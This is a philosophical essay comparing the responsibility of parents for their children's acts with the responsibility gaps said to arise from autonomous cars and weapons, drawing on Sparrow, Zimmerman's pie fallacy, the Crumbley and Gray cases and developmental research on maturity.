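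Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, thinks this underestimates children, who understand a good deal about other people's goals by their first birthday. In one experiment she describes, an adult suddenly stopped taking part in joint activities with children aged 18 and 24 months. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to join in again. But the activities needed two people, so the children may only have wanted to use the adult as a kind of tool.

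Carpenter and her colleagues later used games that a child could also play alone. In one condition, an adult invited the child to play together, and in the other she started playing alongside the child without an invitation. When the adult stopped, most three-year-olds who had accepted the invitation waited for her or tried to bring her back, while those in the other condition mostly carried on by themselves. Two-year-olds often waited in both conditions. In another experiment, a second adult tempted three- and four-year-olds away with a more attractive game. The children were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for example by handing over their tool, if they had agreed to play with the first adult.

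Three-year-olds may therefore have some sense of the obligations that Gilbert describes, though this does not prove that they have made commitments in her sense. *The Sense of Commitment*, a paper proposing a less demanding notion, questions whether the strict philosophical notion applies to young children, because the strict notion requires them to understand common knowledge. But the experiments give us reason to think that a four-year-old can come much closer to meeting Gilbert's conditions than a car can.

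Adults also make collaboration easier for children. Toddlers coordinate quite well with an adult at 18 months but only begin to do so with other toddlers at two or three. *Explaining interindividual differences in toddlers' collaboration with unfamiliar peers* suggests this may be because adults are more competent and give the child more support. These findings count against the view that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, which appears in an abstract published by CASSIS (2023), a research centre at the University of Bonn. A parent and a toddler can tidy up together even though they are far from equals. Unequal status may still be a good reason not to call office software a co-worker.

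Nyholm therefore seems right that a child can collaborate by raking leaves. But we can't tell whether she is collaborating from who started the raking. Butterfill imagines Arch, who tidies the toys only because Hendrik threatens him, and suggests that such control can prevent the two from coordinating around a shared goal. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, similarly deny that someone who helps make hollandaise sauce at gunpoint is truly collaborating. If the child rakes only because she fears her parent, she is serving the parent's goal under supervision without collaborating. And if the parent joins a game the child started, the two are collaborating.

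The bank robbery raises a further problem, because Nyholm needs a child who understands enough to share the aim but not enough to be responsible for pursuing it. A four-year-old who thinks the robbery is a game cannot intend that she and the adult rob a bank, so Köhler's description of her as an instrument seems more accurate. A fourteen-year-old who understands the plan and willingly joins in is collaborating, but few people would say that only the adult is responsible. It is easier to imagine a child who meets both of Nyholm's conditions when the task is raking leaves than when it is robbing a bank.

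### A parent who only watches

Both accounts work best when an adult gets a child to do something. But the child who throws a stone at the neighbour's car acts for her own reasons and against her parent's rule. Her parent is not using her for anything, so Köhler's account gives no reason to hold the parent responsible.

Köhler could try to keep the norms without the idea of use. Someone who keeps a dog as a pet has to train and control it even if it has no job. Köhler derives the norms from more general considerations, such as how much control people have and how likely and serious the harm is. These also apply to a parent minding a child beside parked cars. But we expect much less of a passer-by, even one close enough to catch the child's arm. The parent has a special responsibility because she is the child's guardian, which the instrument account does not explain.

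Supervising a child also has a different purpose from controlling an animal. A trainer who is unsure about a guard dog should keep it locked up, but a parent has to leave a child some room to practise self-control.

Nyholm's account has a different difficulty. The child started throwing stones on her own initiative, so by his test this is individual agency, like playing with her toys, and the parent did not collaborate in the throw. If the child is four, she is not a responsible agent. If a supervisor could be responsible only as a collaborator, no one would be responsible for this ordinary damage, which is the kind of gap Nyholm wanted to rule out for cars.

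His questions lead to a better answer. The parent is supervising the child, can probably stop her, is well placed to see what she is doing and knows how she tends to behave. Only the question about preferences counts against holding the parent responsible, since the throw follows the child's own wishes. The parent is also the child's guardian, so we have good reason to ask whether the parent failed in her duty to supervise, without supposing that the two acted together.

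Collaboration matters when the parent has set the child a task. Suppose a child is raking leaves because her parent told her to, and the rake flicks a stone into a car's windscreen. The parent chose the job, the place and the tool, and so is more responsible than a parent who was only watching her play.

It can also be unclear whether a child is acting under supervision, because Nyholm requires an authority who can intervene. A parent ten metres away can see a four-year-old pick up a stone but may not be able to reach her, and shouting may not help. A sixteen-year-old may hear the shout and throw the stone anyway. In both cases the parent is watching but has little power at that moment over what the child does.

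### Unequal partners and several supervisors

*Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (Strasser, 2021) draws a distinction that helps explain the guardian's special position. Responsibility can be divided by the abilities each partner brings to an interaction, such as predicting what the other will do, foreseeing the consequences and intervening. It can also be divided by established social relationships, such as those between parents and children or superiors and employees, which assign a larger share to one side before anything happens.

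A parent usually has both the supervisory relationship with the child and the relevant skills. When a child has a relevant skill that the adult lacks at that moment, Strasser thinks it reasonable to give the relationship more weight. For example, a ten-year-old crossing the road with her father may notice a cyclist before he does, but he is still in charge of getting them across safely.

Strasser doubts that we should treat machines like children in this respect. A machine may process more data than a person and react faster, and the person may be unable to predict what it will do. In a driving lesson, the instructor takes over when a situation is too difficult for the learner. She is more responsible because of her greater ability and her role. Strasser imagines replacing the instructor with a driving assistance system. If we judged only by ability, the machine would have the larger share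 of responsibility, but our established social relationships assign responsibility only to humans. Strasser suggests such cases may give us reason to reconsider those relationships.

This gives too much weight to speed and memory. Unusually quick reactions do not make a child more blameworthy if she cannot see why she should have acted differently. Strasser also acknowledges that it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be responsible if nobody could punish it.

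In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) suggest that future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions, something between a tool and a full partner. The phrase already suits a child who is helping to rake leaves, although she may lose interest and decide to throw stones instead. Strasser and Wilby describe a basic difference between these two kinds of junior partner. An artificial agent may be an expert at finding the means to a goal but cannot evaluate or reconsider the goal itself, whereas a four-year-old has plenty of goals of her own but little skill in pursuing them.

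In all these cases, one person is clearly in charge. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) objects that Nyholm's questions may point to several people. One person may be able to stop the car and another to update its software, while a third is best placed to observe it and a fourth has preferences that it follows. These people need not share an aim or collaborate with each other, even if the car collaborates with each of them. For example, if a car crashes on the way to the grocery store, its owner wanted to go shopping, while the company that determined the route was providing a service.

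De Jong argues that responsibility gaps can remain even after we have identified everyone involved. Several independent groups may have developed the software without a clear hierarchy, so it may be very hard to establish who is responsible for what. Blaming each person a little also may not add up to the amount of blame that seems appropriate.

Children often have several supervisors too. Suppose the ten-year-old throws the stone while a babysitter is minding her. Her mother made the rule against throwing stones, and her grandfather has been teaching her to knock tin cans off a wall. The babysitter could have stopped her, but the grandfather has a better idea of how hard she can throw. The adults had no common plan, and the grandfather may not have known about the rule.

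We can still say a lot about who is responsible. The babysitter had agreed to watch the child that afternoon, so we would first ask whether he was paying attention. The grandfather may also be partly responsible if he never told the child where it was safe to throw. It is harder to assign responsibility if nobody knows who is in charge, as when two parents at a party each assume that the other is watching. Even so, both may be at fault for not checking. Poor coordination can make it difficult to work out what each person is responsible for, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

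De Jong has a stronger case when everyone took reasonable care and the harm came from a combination none of them could have foreseen. The mother's rule, the grandfather's lessons and the babysitter's brief trip indoors might each have been sensible. Köhler would call the broken windscreen an accident, and for a ten-year-old with a stone that seems right. Calling deaths an accident would be harder to accept if a company had put thousands of cars on the road and could expect some of them to kill people. But the company would then have known about the risk, and under Köhler's own norms we would have to ask whether it should have taken it.

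## Whether the shares of child and guardian must add up

De Jong's worry that many small amounts of blame may not add up to enough assumes that there is an amount they should reach. People often talk about children in a similar way, saying that responsibility passes from parent to child as she grows, as if the two were dividing a fixed amount. If so, the parent loses whatever responsibility the child gains. But the shares might add up to less than the whole, leaving some of the responsibility for a harm with nobody, or to more, if two people can each be fully responsible for the same thing.

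### Sparrow on child soldiers and autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) gives the best-known argument that the shares can fall short. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this for the same reason would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

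Sparrow considers the programmers first. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do "once they have left their care". He then argues that the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it out. The officer may seem a better candidate than the programmers because we hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, but a shell does not choose where to land. The machine itself could be responsible only if it could be punished, which he thinks requires an ability to suffer in ways that would move us.

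Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and that their relatives should be able to learn who killed them and why. He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's example of agents already in this position is child soldiers. A commander does not control a child soldier, because the child could choose to do something else. This is true even if the child is reliable, and a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. But the child does not understand the morality of killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow therefore thinks that when an army of children kills civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

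He describes a region with fuzzy edges. Below it are things with little or no independence, whose effects we attribute to whoever put them there. Above it are full moral agents, who answer for themselves. An agent in the middle is too independent for anyone else to be responsible for what she does and too immature to be responsible herself. The argument that there are such agents has three premises:

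1. If an agent chooses her own act, nobody else is responsible for it.
2. An agent is responsible for her own act only if she understands what is morally at stake well enough to deserve punishment.
3. Some agents choose their own acts but lack this understanding.

The third premise is true of many children. The second is close to what capacity theorists believe, although they need not tie responsibility so closely to punishment. The first is doubtful. Sparrow says that if an act really comes from an agent's own ends, we cannot hold others responsible for it. This makes responsibility exclusive, but not a fixed sum. If it were a fixed sum, the child would gain whatever responsibility her commander lost, but in Sparrow's middle region the commander has lost his share before the child can bear any.

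### Negligence and tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept that there is such a gap in responsibility but deny that child soldiers fall into it. Their example of a real gap is the 1993 murder of James Bulger, a British toddler, by two ten-year-old boys who abducted him while his mother was briefly distracted. Simpson and Müller suppose that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder. If so, they say, no one is fully morally responsible for James's death.

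They contrast this with the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller think the same reasoning applies when the task is permissible. It is negligent to give a child a tool that takes more skill and moral judgement than she has. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone cannot excuse himself by saying that she could nearly drive.

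This is a good reply to Sparrow's first premise. The child soldier chooses to fire, and her commander is still responsible because he chose to arm a child. (Nyholm's reply, that a supervised machine does not act independently enough to create a gap, does not challenge that premise.) Sparrow might answer that the commander is responsible for arming her but not for the particular deaths. But arming her was wrong in large part because such deaths were likely, and Kony wanted them to happen.

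Their verdict on the Bulger case is less convincing. An English jury convicted both boys of murder, and even someone who thinks that was too harsh might hold each of them responsible to a considerable degree. If nobody was *fully* responsible, it does not follow that nobody was responsible. The sense that there is too little blame to match so terrible a death again presupposes that a death calls for a certain amount.

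Simpson and Müller also describe harms for which nobody is to blame. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons and an inspector approves it. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if it collapses after the kind of rain expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because building it to withstand such rain would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability a thing ought to have its *tolerance level*.

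How much risk people should tolerate depends on who bears it as well as how many will be hurt. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves about 20 deaths. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. About 11 people would die under this policy, one from the large group and ten from the small one. It still seems wrong, because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. For the same reason, Simpson and Müller would allow an autonomous weapon that sometimes kills civilians only if it put those civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and at as little risk as the technology allows.

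We can judge the risks that children pose in this way too. Neighbours have some reason to put up with an occasional cracked windscreen. They have far less reason to put up with a loaded gun within a child's reach, because it could kill someone, locking it away is easy, and they get nothing in return for the danger. The tolerance level here should be close to what Simpson and Müller call strict, where somebody is to blame for every failure unless they have an excuse.

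### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that the programmers are not to blame, that it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer, and that it would be unfair simply to assign the blame to an officer. But they think that someone of high enough rank, such as a president or a general, could agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Accepting it would be a condition of holding the office, and the officeholder would also get the praise if the weapons behaved well. They think the army should not use the weapons if nobody is willing to accept this responsibility.

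Champagne and Tonkens deny that this is scapegoating, since the person consents. They compare it to a ship's captain accepting blame for what her officers do, even when nothing she did led to it. They also think that owning up to what a child does is part of a parent's role.

Consent can transfer some burdens. Someone who guarantees a loan has to pay if the borrower does not. It is much harder to see how consent could transfer blame. If a friend offers to take the blame for your shoplifting, the shop may leave you alone, but your friend is still not a thief. A general who accepts responsibility for dangerous weapons without checking them is at fault for recklessness, with or without the agreement. A general who checked them thoroughly has only agreed to be punished for something that was not his fault.

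Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that their proposal makes good policy but does not create a real moral link between the person and the act. They reply that we need not require the person to have played any causal part. Accepting this means giving up the idea that blame is a response to what someone did, which doesn't seem worth doing for a tidier allocation of blame.

Their proposal also suits generals better than parents. It is meant to make a general hesitate to use the weapons, and he can always decide not to. Parents ought to give a child some freedom, so holding them guilty of everything she does with it would mean blaming them for the results of doing what they should.

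### Are responsibility gaps possible?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

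This argument works against their definition but not against every idea of a gap. It can be true both that someone *ought* to be responsible for a harm and that nobody is. If a town has not appointed a lifeguard for its public swimming pool, no lifeguard has failed to do the job, but swimmers can still complain that there should have been one. Sparrow's complaint about war is similar. He thinks an army should not kill people in ways that leave nobody to answer for it.

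Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see responsibility gaps that are not there. People may assume that somebody must be to blame for a bad result that was an accident. They may also look only at whoever was closest to the harm and overlook those who designed, approved or maintained the machine. Designers, approvers and maintainers can be to blame indirectly, much as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash he could no longer avoid because he could have decided, while sober, not to drive. Some writers fear that people could exploit responsibility gaps to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that anyone who arranges this is to blame for arranging it.

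They also object to Sparrow motivating his example by comparing the machine to a human being, who would face a war crimes charge for doing the same thing. They think he should have compared it to a young child, whom nobody would blame. That seems right about the machine, but someone else may still be responsible. If a four-year-old shoots her brother, people will not blame her, but they will want to know how she got hold of a gun.

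Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, because they want to replace the responsibility gap with a *control gap*. An agent has a control gap when it has less control over what it does than it ought to have, and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. Those who make or deploy an artificial agent have a duty to close the gap. They can improve the agent's own ability to respond to moral reasons, put a competent person in a position to step in, install safety barriers, or change the conditions in which the agent operates. Parents do much the same when they teach a child, watch her, lock the gun cabinet and send her to play away from the cars.

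This fits a guardian's duty to supervise, which also varies with the child and the situation. A sixteen-year-old who is usually safe with a rifle may not be safe with one during a week when he is talking about killing people. A parent who leaves a gun lying around that week has failed to close a control gap, even if the boy fully understands that murder is wrong.

### The pie fallacy

In his 1985 article "Sharing Responsibility", Michael Zimmerman criticised the idea that responsibility for an outcome is a fixed amount, so that each person's share shrinks as more people become involved. He compared this supposed fixed amount to a pie, and belief in it is now called the "pie fallacy".

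Suppose two sixteen-year-old girls, neither of whom knows about the other, throw stones at the same windscreen at the same moment. Either stone alone would have broken it. Each girl did what she would have done alone, with the same result, yet dividing the responsibility between them would make each only half as responsible. Zimmerman concludes that how responsible a person is for something depends on facts about her and her connection to the outcome, such as what her act caused, whether she was in control of it and what she could foresee, and not on how responsible anyone else is.

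Zimmerman thinks this remains true if it took both stones to break the windscreen. Some who otherwise agree with him think this goes too far. Since neither stone was enough, each girl only contributed to the damage, and she may be a little less responsible than if her stone had broken the windscreen alone. But this reduction doesn't depend on the other girl's guilt. It would be just as large if a falling branch, which nobody would blame, had taken the place of the other girl's stone.

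A similar comparison helps when one person acts after another. A man lights the fuse of a bomb, but it fizzles out. A passer-by who hates the intended victim relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The first man seems less responsible than if the bomb had gone off when he lit the fuse. He would seem less responsible in the same way if lightning had relit it, and lightning cannot take on responsibility. So the reduction does not show that the passer-by has taken over part of the first man's responsibility.

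This undermines Sparrow's first premise. A child soldier's ability to make her own choices does not by itself clear her commander, just as Omar's free choice to kill does not clear Stringer in Blomberg's story about revenge. Blomberg calls someone "fully" blameworthy if he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw, and two people can meet that standard for the same death.

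Sometimes one person does become more responsible as another becomes less so. A commander may drug and terrorise a child until she can hardly think about what she is doing. This gives him more control over the killing she does and leaves her less able to respond to reasons against it. But both changes result from what he did to her, not from each other.

As a child grows up, she usually becomes more responsible for what she does, while her parent's duty to supervise her shrinks. This may be why responsibility looks like a fixed total divided between them. But if the parent's duty hasn't weakened in a particular case, the parent may be as responsible as before.

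### A gun within reach at four, ten and sixteen

The following example shows how much it matters whether the shares must add up. Suppose a child kills someone with a parent's gun. The table considers a careless parent, who left the gun loaded and within reach, and a careful parent, who locked it in a safe and had no reason to think the child could open it. The numbers are only illustrative, with 0 meaning not responsible for the death at all and 1 meaning fully responsible.

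| Child's age | Child | Either parent, if the total must be 1 | Careless parent, judged independently | Careful parent, judged independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the total must be 1, the careless parent's share falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the child gets older, although the parent did the same thing each time. The victim's family would then have hardly any complaint against a parent who left a loaded gun beside an angry teenager. A fixed total is also unfair to the careful parent, who would be 0.9 responsible because a four-year-old somehow got into a locked safe. Someone could assign the remainder to other people, such as the maker of the safe, but they may have done nothing wrong either.

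When we judge each person independently, the child's and the careless parent's figures add up to 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 at the three ages. With the careful parent, they add up to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Totals above 1 may look like too much responsibility, and totals below 1 like Sparrow's gap, but only if we expect them to come to 1. If a four-year-old opens a safe that nobody thought she could open, the death was probably an accident.

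The careless parent's figure might fall below 0.9, because parents can usually trust a sixteen-year-old more than a toddler to leave a gun alone. It might also rise, because a sixteen-year-old knows how to load and aim a gun and may have talked about using it. The figures don't measure how bad each person's conduct was. A teenager who means to kill is more to blame than a careless parent, even if both are 0.9 responsible for the death.

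### The Crumbley and Gray cases

American courts have recently punished parents and their teenage sons for the same deaths. In November 2021, Ethan Crumbley, who was 15, killed four students at Oxford High School in Michigan with his father's handgun. He was charged as an adult, pleaded guilty and received life without parole. In 2024, separate juries convicted his parents, Jennifer and James Crumbley, of involuntary manslaughter, one count for each student. Both are serving 10 to 15 years. According to ABC News' *Oxford High School mass shooter Ethan Crumbley's parents ask that their convictions* (2026), they were the first parents in the United States convicted of crimes connected with a mass shooting by their child.

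On the day of the shooting, the school had called the parents in to discuss drawings their son had made in a maths class, which showed a gun and the words "the thoughts won't stop". Prosecutors argued that the parents therefore knew he might soon turn violent. At an appeal hearing on 8 December 2026, the parents' lawyers replied that neither parent could have known of his plan. Jennifer Crumbley's lawyer also objected that the trial judge had told the jury to consider the civil-law rule that parents have a duty to control a minor child to prevent harm to others. He argued that this rule was not made for a child who secretly plans a crime. The appeals court could uphold the convictions, order new trials or dismiss the charges, according to WHMI's *Parents of Oxford HS Shooter Appeal Convictions*. CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review* reports that the state's highest court has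 also sent the son's sentence back for review.

In September 2024, Colt Gray, then 14, killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in Georgia. His father, Colin Gray, admitted to providing the rifle, and a jury convicted him of second-degree murder and other charges, according to 6abc's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting* (2026). In July 2026, the same judge sentenced them both within days of each other. The son, who had pleaded guilty, got life without parole, and the father got 15 years. The district attorney had asked for 80 years for the father, according to Brumback's *Father who gave gun to school shooter will spend years in prison* (2026), and the father's lawyer had asked for ten years in prison and ten on probation. The judge described all the father's crimes as negligence "tethered to the tragedy committed by his son".

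These outcomes are hard to reconcile with a fixed total of responsibility. Colt Gray received the heaviest sentence an American court can impose on someone who was 14 at the time of the crime. If that meant he bore all the responsibility, none would be left for his father. The father's shorter sentence is easy to explain without assuming that his son's responsibility reduced his own, because he was negligent and his son meant to kill.

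The Crumbley appeal is at least about the right questions, though courts can be wrong and some people will think 15 years is too long for negligence. The reported arguments are mostly about what the parents could have known and what duty they had, not about how much blame is left after their son's share is subtracted. Lawyers could make the second kind of argument by using the "autonomy doctrine" that Blomberg describes in Anglo-American criminal law, which holds that a second person's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between what the first person did and the harm. Blomberg rejects it as a moral principle but allows that the law may have other reasons to keep it. It would be an especially poor principle for parents, because part of their duty is to keep their children from doing harm on purpose.

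If child and parents divided a fixed total of responsibility, it would be contradictory to treat a boy as an adult at his own trial and as a child at his parents' trial. Without a fixed total, a fifteen-year-old may understand killing well enough to be responsible for it and still be young enough that his parents ought to keep guns away from him. Prosecutors would then contradict themselves only if they told one jury that he could control himself and the other that he could not. Convicting his parents does not settle whether he deserves the same punishment as an adult.

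### Blame and compensation

Compensation has a fixed total because the loss it covers is fixed. If replacing a neighbour's windscreen costs £400, he can fairly claim £400 in total, however many people were at fault. If the sixteen-year-old who broke it pays £100 from her wages, her parent owes him at most £300. The fixed total is no guide to how much blame each of them deserves. Many legal systems let an injured person recover the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then divide the cost among themselves. Under this rule, each is liable for the entire loss, but the neighbour can't collect it twice.

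Apologies do not work like this. The neighbour can accept a full apology from the girl, and one from her parent is still just as appropriate. A parent who says "She's sixteen, she can pay for it herself" may be right about the bill. But if the parent watched her pick up the stone and said nothing, her paying does not excuse the parent's silence.

A company, like a careful parent, may owe compensation without being to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of mefloquine, a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. Suppose the drug is worth having as long as no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinates. A company that stays within that limit is not to blame for selling the drug, but it may still have to compensate a patient who hallucinates. An advance agreement like the one Champagne and Tonkens propose suits such cases because an army can promise to pay for what its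 weapons destroy even if nobody is at fault.

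## When responsibility shifts: the evidence on maturity and the ages set by law

A girl who throws a stone at a neighbour's car is hardly to blame at four and largely to blame at sixteen, when her parent also has much less duty to supervise her. Both changes depend at least partly on how she matures. Psychologists can measure some aspects of maturity, but legislators have had to set ages without waiting for the results.

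### Four shapes the shift could take

The simplest possibility is that children become responsible at a single threshold. We would expect this if the abilities to see reasons and to act on them developed together, quickly, and at about the same age in most children.

She might instead become a little more responsible every year, which would fit Coates and Swenson's view that reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees. Evidence that all the relevant abilities grow slowly and evenly would support this kind of gradual change.

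Responsibility could also shift at different ages for different kinds of acts. A child might become responsible for a planned lie at a younger age than for hitting someone in a temper. This is likely if different acts require different abilities and those abilities mature at different times.

Finally, other people could presume that a young child is not responsible unless someone shows that she is, and presume the opposite once she reaches a certain age. A presumption is what others assume when they do not know what a child can do, so it is compatible with any of the other shapes. It makes most sense if children of the same age differ widely and there is a workable way to find out what a particular child can do.

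### How children come to judge by intention

In the early 1930s the psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that young children judge misdeeds by the damage done. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* describes a typical test in which one character means well but accidentally breaks 15 cups, and another accidentally breaks one cup while misbehaving. Children of six or seven thought the first character was naughtier, while older children chose the second.

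Blame is largely a response to someone's ill will or carelessness. A child who thinks naughtiness depends on how much got broken does not yet understand what her parents object to when they blame her.

In *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (2013), Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard two stories. In one pair, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and another throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The researchers asked whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished. Between the ages of four and eight, the share of children who condemned the accident fell by about 40 percentage points. The share who condemned the failed attempt rose by about 20 points, but only when children heard that story second, so this finding is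 less secure.

Children judged whether a boy was naughty differently from whether he should be punished. In their first answers, 34% called the boy who caused an accident naughty, but 53% would punish him. For the boy who tried and failed to do harm, the figures were 77% and 56%. Four-year-olds answered the two questions almost alike, and the difference grew with age. Cushman and colleagues argue that children first learn to judge naughtiness by intention and later come to base punishment partly on intention too. Even adults don't base punishment entirely on intention, since they punish a reckless driver more for hitting a person than for hitting a tree.

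The age at which children pass such tests depends heavily on the test. More than a quarter of the four-year-olds' responses in Boston were unusable because the child had misunderstood the story. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, researchers acted out the stories with puppets, and four-year-olds judged them by what the puppets had tried to do, even when the outcome was the opposite. Three-year-olds did this less reliably. Some children who condemn an accident may think the person was careless, a possibility that *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* examines. If so, they are making a reasonable judgement about negligence.

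Outcomes still matter to older children. *Inter-group trade-off between intentions and outcomes in children's forgiveness*, published in December 2025, reports that children forgave more readily when things turned out well, but forgave deliberate wrongs very little even then. These findings make it hard to name an age at which children start to understand blame, because it could be three in a task with puppets and eight in a task with broken cups.

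### Reasoning before self-restraint

By about age eight, most children know much about what makes an act blameworthy. Acting on that knowledge takes self-control, which seems to keep developing for much longer. In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They measured what they call cognitive capacity with tests of verbal fluency and memory, such as repeating a string of digits backwards.

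They also measured psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain oneself when something is exciting or risky. They combined a questionnaire about resisting peer pressure with three tasks, which measured whether people would wait for a larger reward, whether they learned to avoid the losing decks in a card game, and how long they thought before starting a puzzle.

Icenogle and colleagues found that, on average, cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and then changed little. Psychosocial maturity rose steadily and was still rising after 18. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and propose one legal boundary, perhaps at 16, for decisions that people can make calmly, and another, at 18 or later, for decisions where pressure or excitement may cloud their judgement.

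This is good evidence for shifting responsibility domain by domain. It suggests that a sixteen-year-old who spends a week planning to break a neighbour's windscreen is more like an adult than one who does it on a dare. But the pattern does not hold in every country. Psychosocial maturity showed no significant trend with age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-20s. Using the same data, Icenogle (2018) reports in her dissertation, *Coming of Age*, that in some countries self-restraint matured at the same age as reasoning or earlier. She concludes that it is unclear how the results should guide policy outside the United States.

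The tests also measured moral abilities only indirectly. Someone who is slow at repeating digits backwards may still understand why she should not throw stones at cars. Because the researchers compared people of different ages at one time, some of the differences could come from how each generation grew up.

*A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) avoided that last problem by testing the same 1,093 young people at about 10, 14, 17 and 21. On average, participants improved between 10 and 17 on tests of planning, working memory and resisting a habitual response. In the planning test, which involved moving balls between pegs in as few moves as possible, the average score rose from 1.89 to 2.37 out of 4. Icenogle and colleagues drew most of their youngest participants from the same long-running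 project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

On two of the three tests, progress slowed after 17. That result is less certain, because the pandemic kept some sites out of the last round and some participants took the tests on their own computers. Still, neither study found an age at which ability suddenly jumps. Research on the brain also suggests gradual development. According to *Neurodevelopmental justice*, a 2026 article on criminal responsibility in Puerto Rico, many features of the prefrontal cortex are close to their adult state by mid-adolescence, while others go on maturing into early adulthood. The article adds that these differences do not translate directly into behaviour.

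### What an average says about one child

On the planning test that Folker and colleagues used, children of the same age differed by more than the average child gained between 10 and 17. The average gain was about 0.5 points, while the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was about 0.7 at both ages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ten-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen seventeen-year-old about three times in ten.

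Age was also a weak guide to self-restraint in the 11-country study, where it accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. Combining more tests can produce scores that match age more closely. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* used tests of self-control, risk-taking and responses to emotion to estimate the ages of 141 adolescents to within about ten months. Even so, boys who were further into puberty than their peers scored as less mature for their age.

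Testing a child once would not establish how she will develop. Folker and colleagues conclude that children who do better than their peers at 10 generally stay ahead, but the correlation between planning scores at 10 and at 17 was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank. The correlation may be low partly because the test is short and imprecise, which is another reason not to rely on it to judge an individual child.

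Children who get into trouble may also differ from other children their age. Liu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Peer assumption*, compared 187 young offenders in detention in one Chinese province with 2,449 students in another. The offenders scored lower on empathy and self-control. On the self-control scale, which runs from 36 to 180, they averaged 109 and the students 124. The two groups did not differ significantly in "dialectical thinking", but the questionnaire used for this measured how people cope with contradiction and change more than whether they know right from wrong.

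These results come from young people's self-reports, and the offenders answered under the guidance of detention staff. Self-reports can mislead. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 3,208 Chinese students in which older students reported less self-control than younger ones, the reverse of what laboratory tests usually find. But if young offenders do have less self-control than their classmates, a court that relies on the average for their age will expect too much of them.

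Psychologists can show that 16-year-olds have less self-control on average than 25-year-olds, but they cannot tell us how much is enough. Whether a 16-year-old has enough to deserve blame for breaking a windscreen is a moral question. A standard that excused most 16-year-olds would also excuse many adults.

A neighbour who knows nothing about a particular child can use the averages to decide what to expect. He should expect a ten-year-old to know that breaking his windscreen was wrong, but be less confident that she could have stopped herself while her friends were cheering. To judge her fairly, he still has to find out what happened. As Burroughs pointed out, a child's capacities are hard to assess in practice, so it matters who gets the benefit of the doubt.

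### The presumptions at seven and fourteen

Under English common law, nobody could convict a child under seven of a crime. From seven to thirteen, courts presumed that a child was *doli incapax*, Latin for incapable of wrongdoing, but the prosecution could rebut this by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. From fourteen, the child had the same capacity for crime as an adult. Parliament later raised the minimum age of criminal responsibility, which reached ten in 1963.

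Prosecutors overcame the presumption in 1993 at the trial of the two ten-year-olds who killed James Bulger. In 1997 the government argued that the presumption went against common sense because children of ten know right from wrong. Parliament abolished it in 1998. English law now considers ten-year-olds as capable of committing a crime as adults, although courts sentence children differently.

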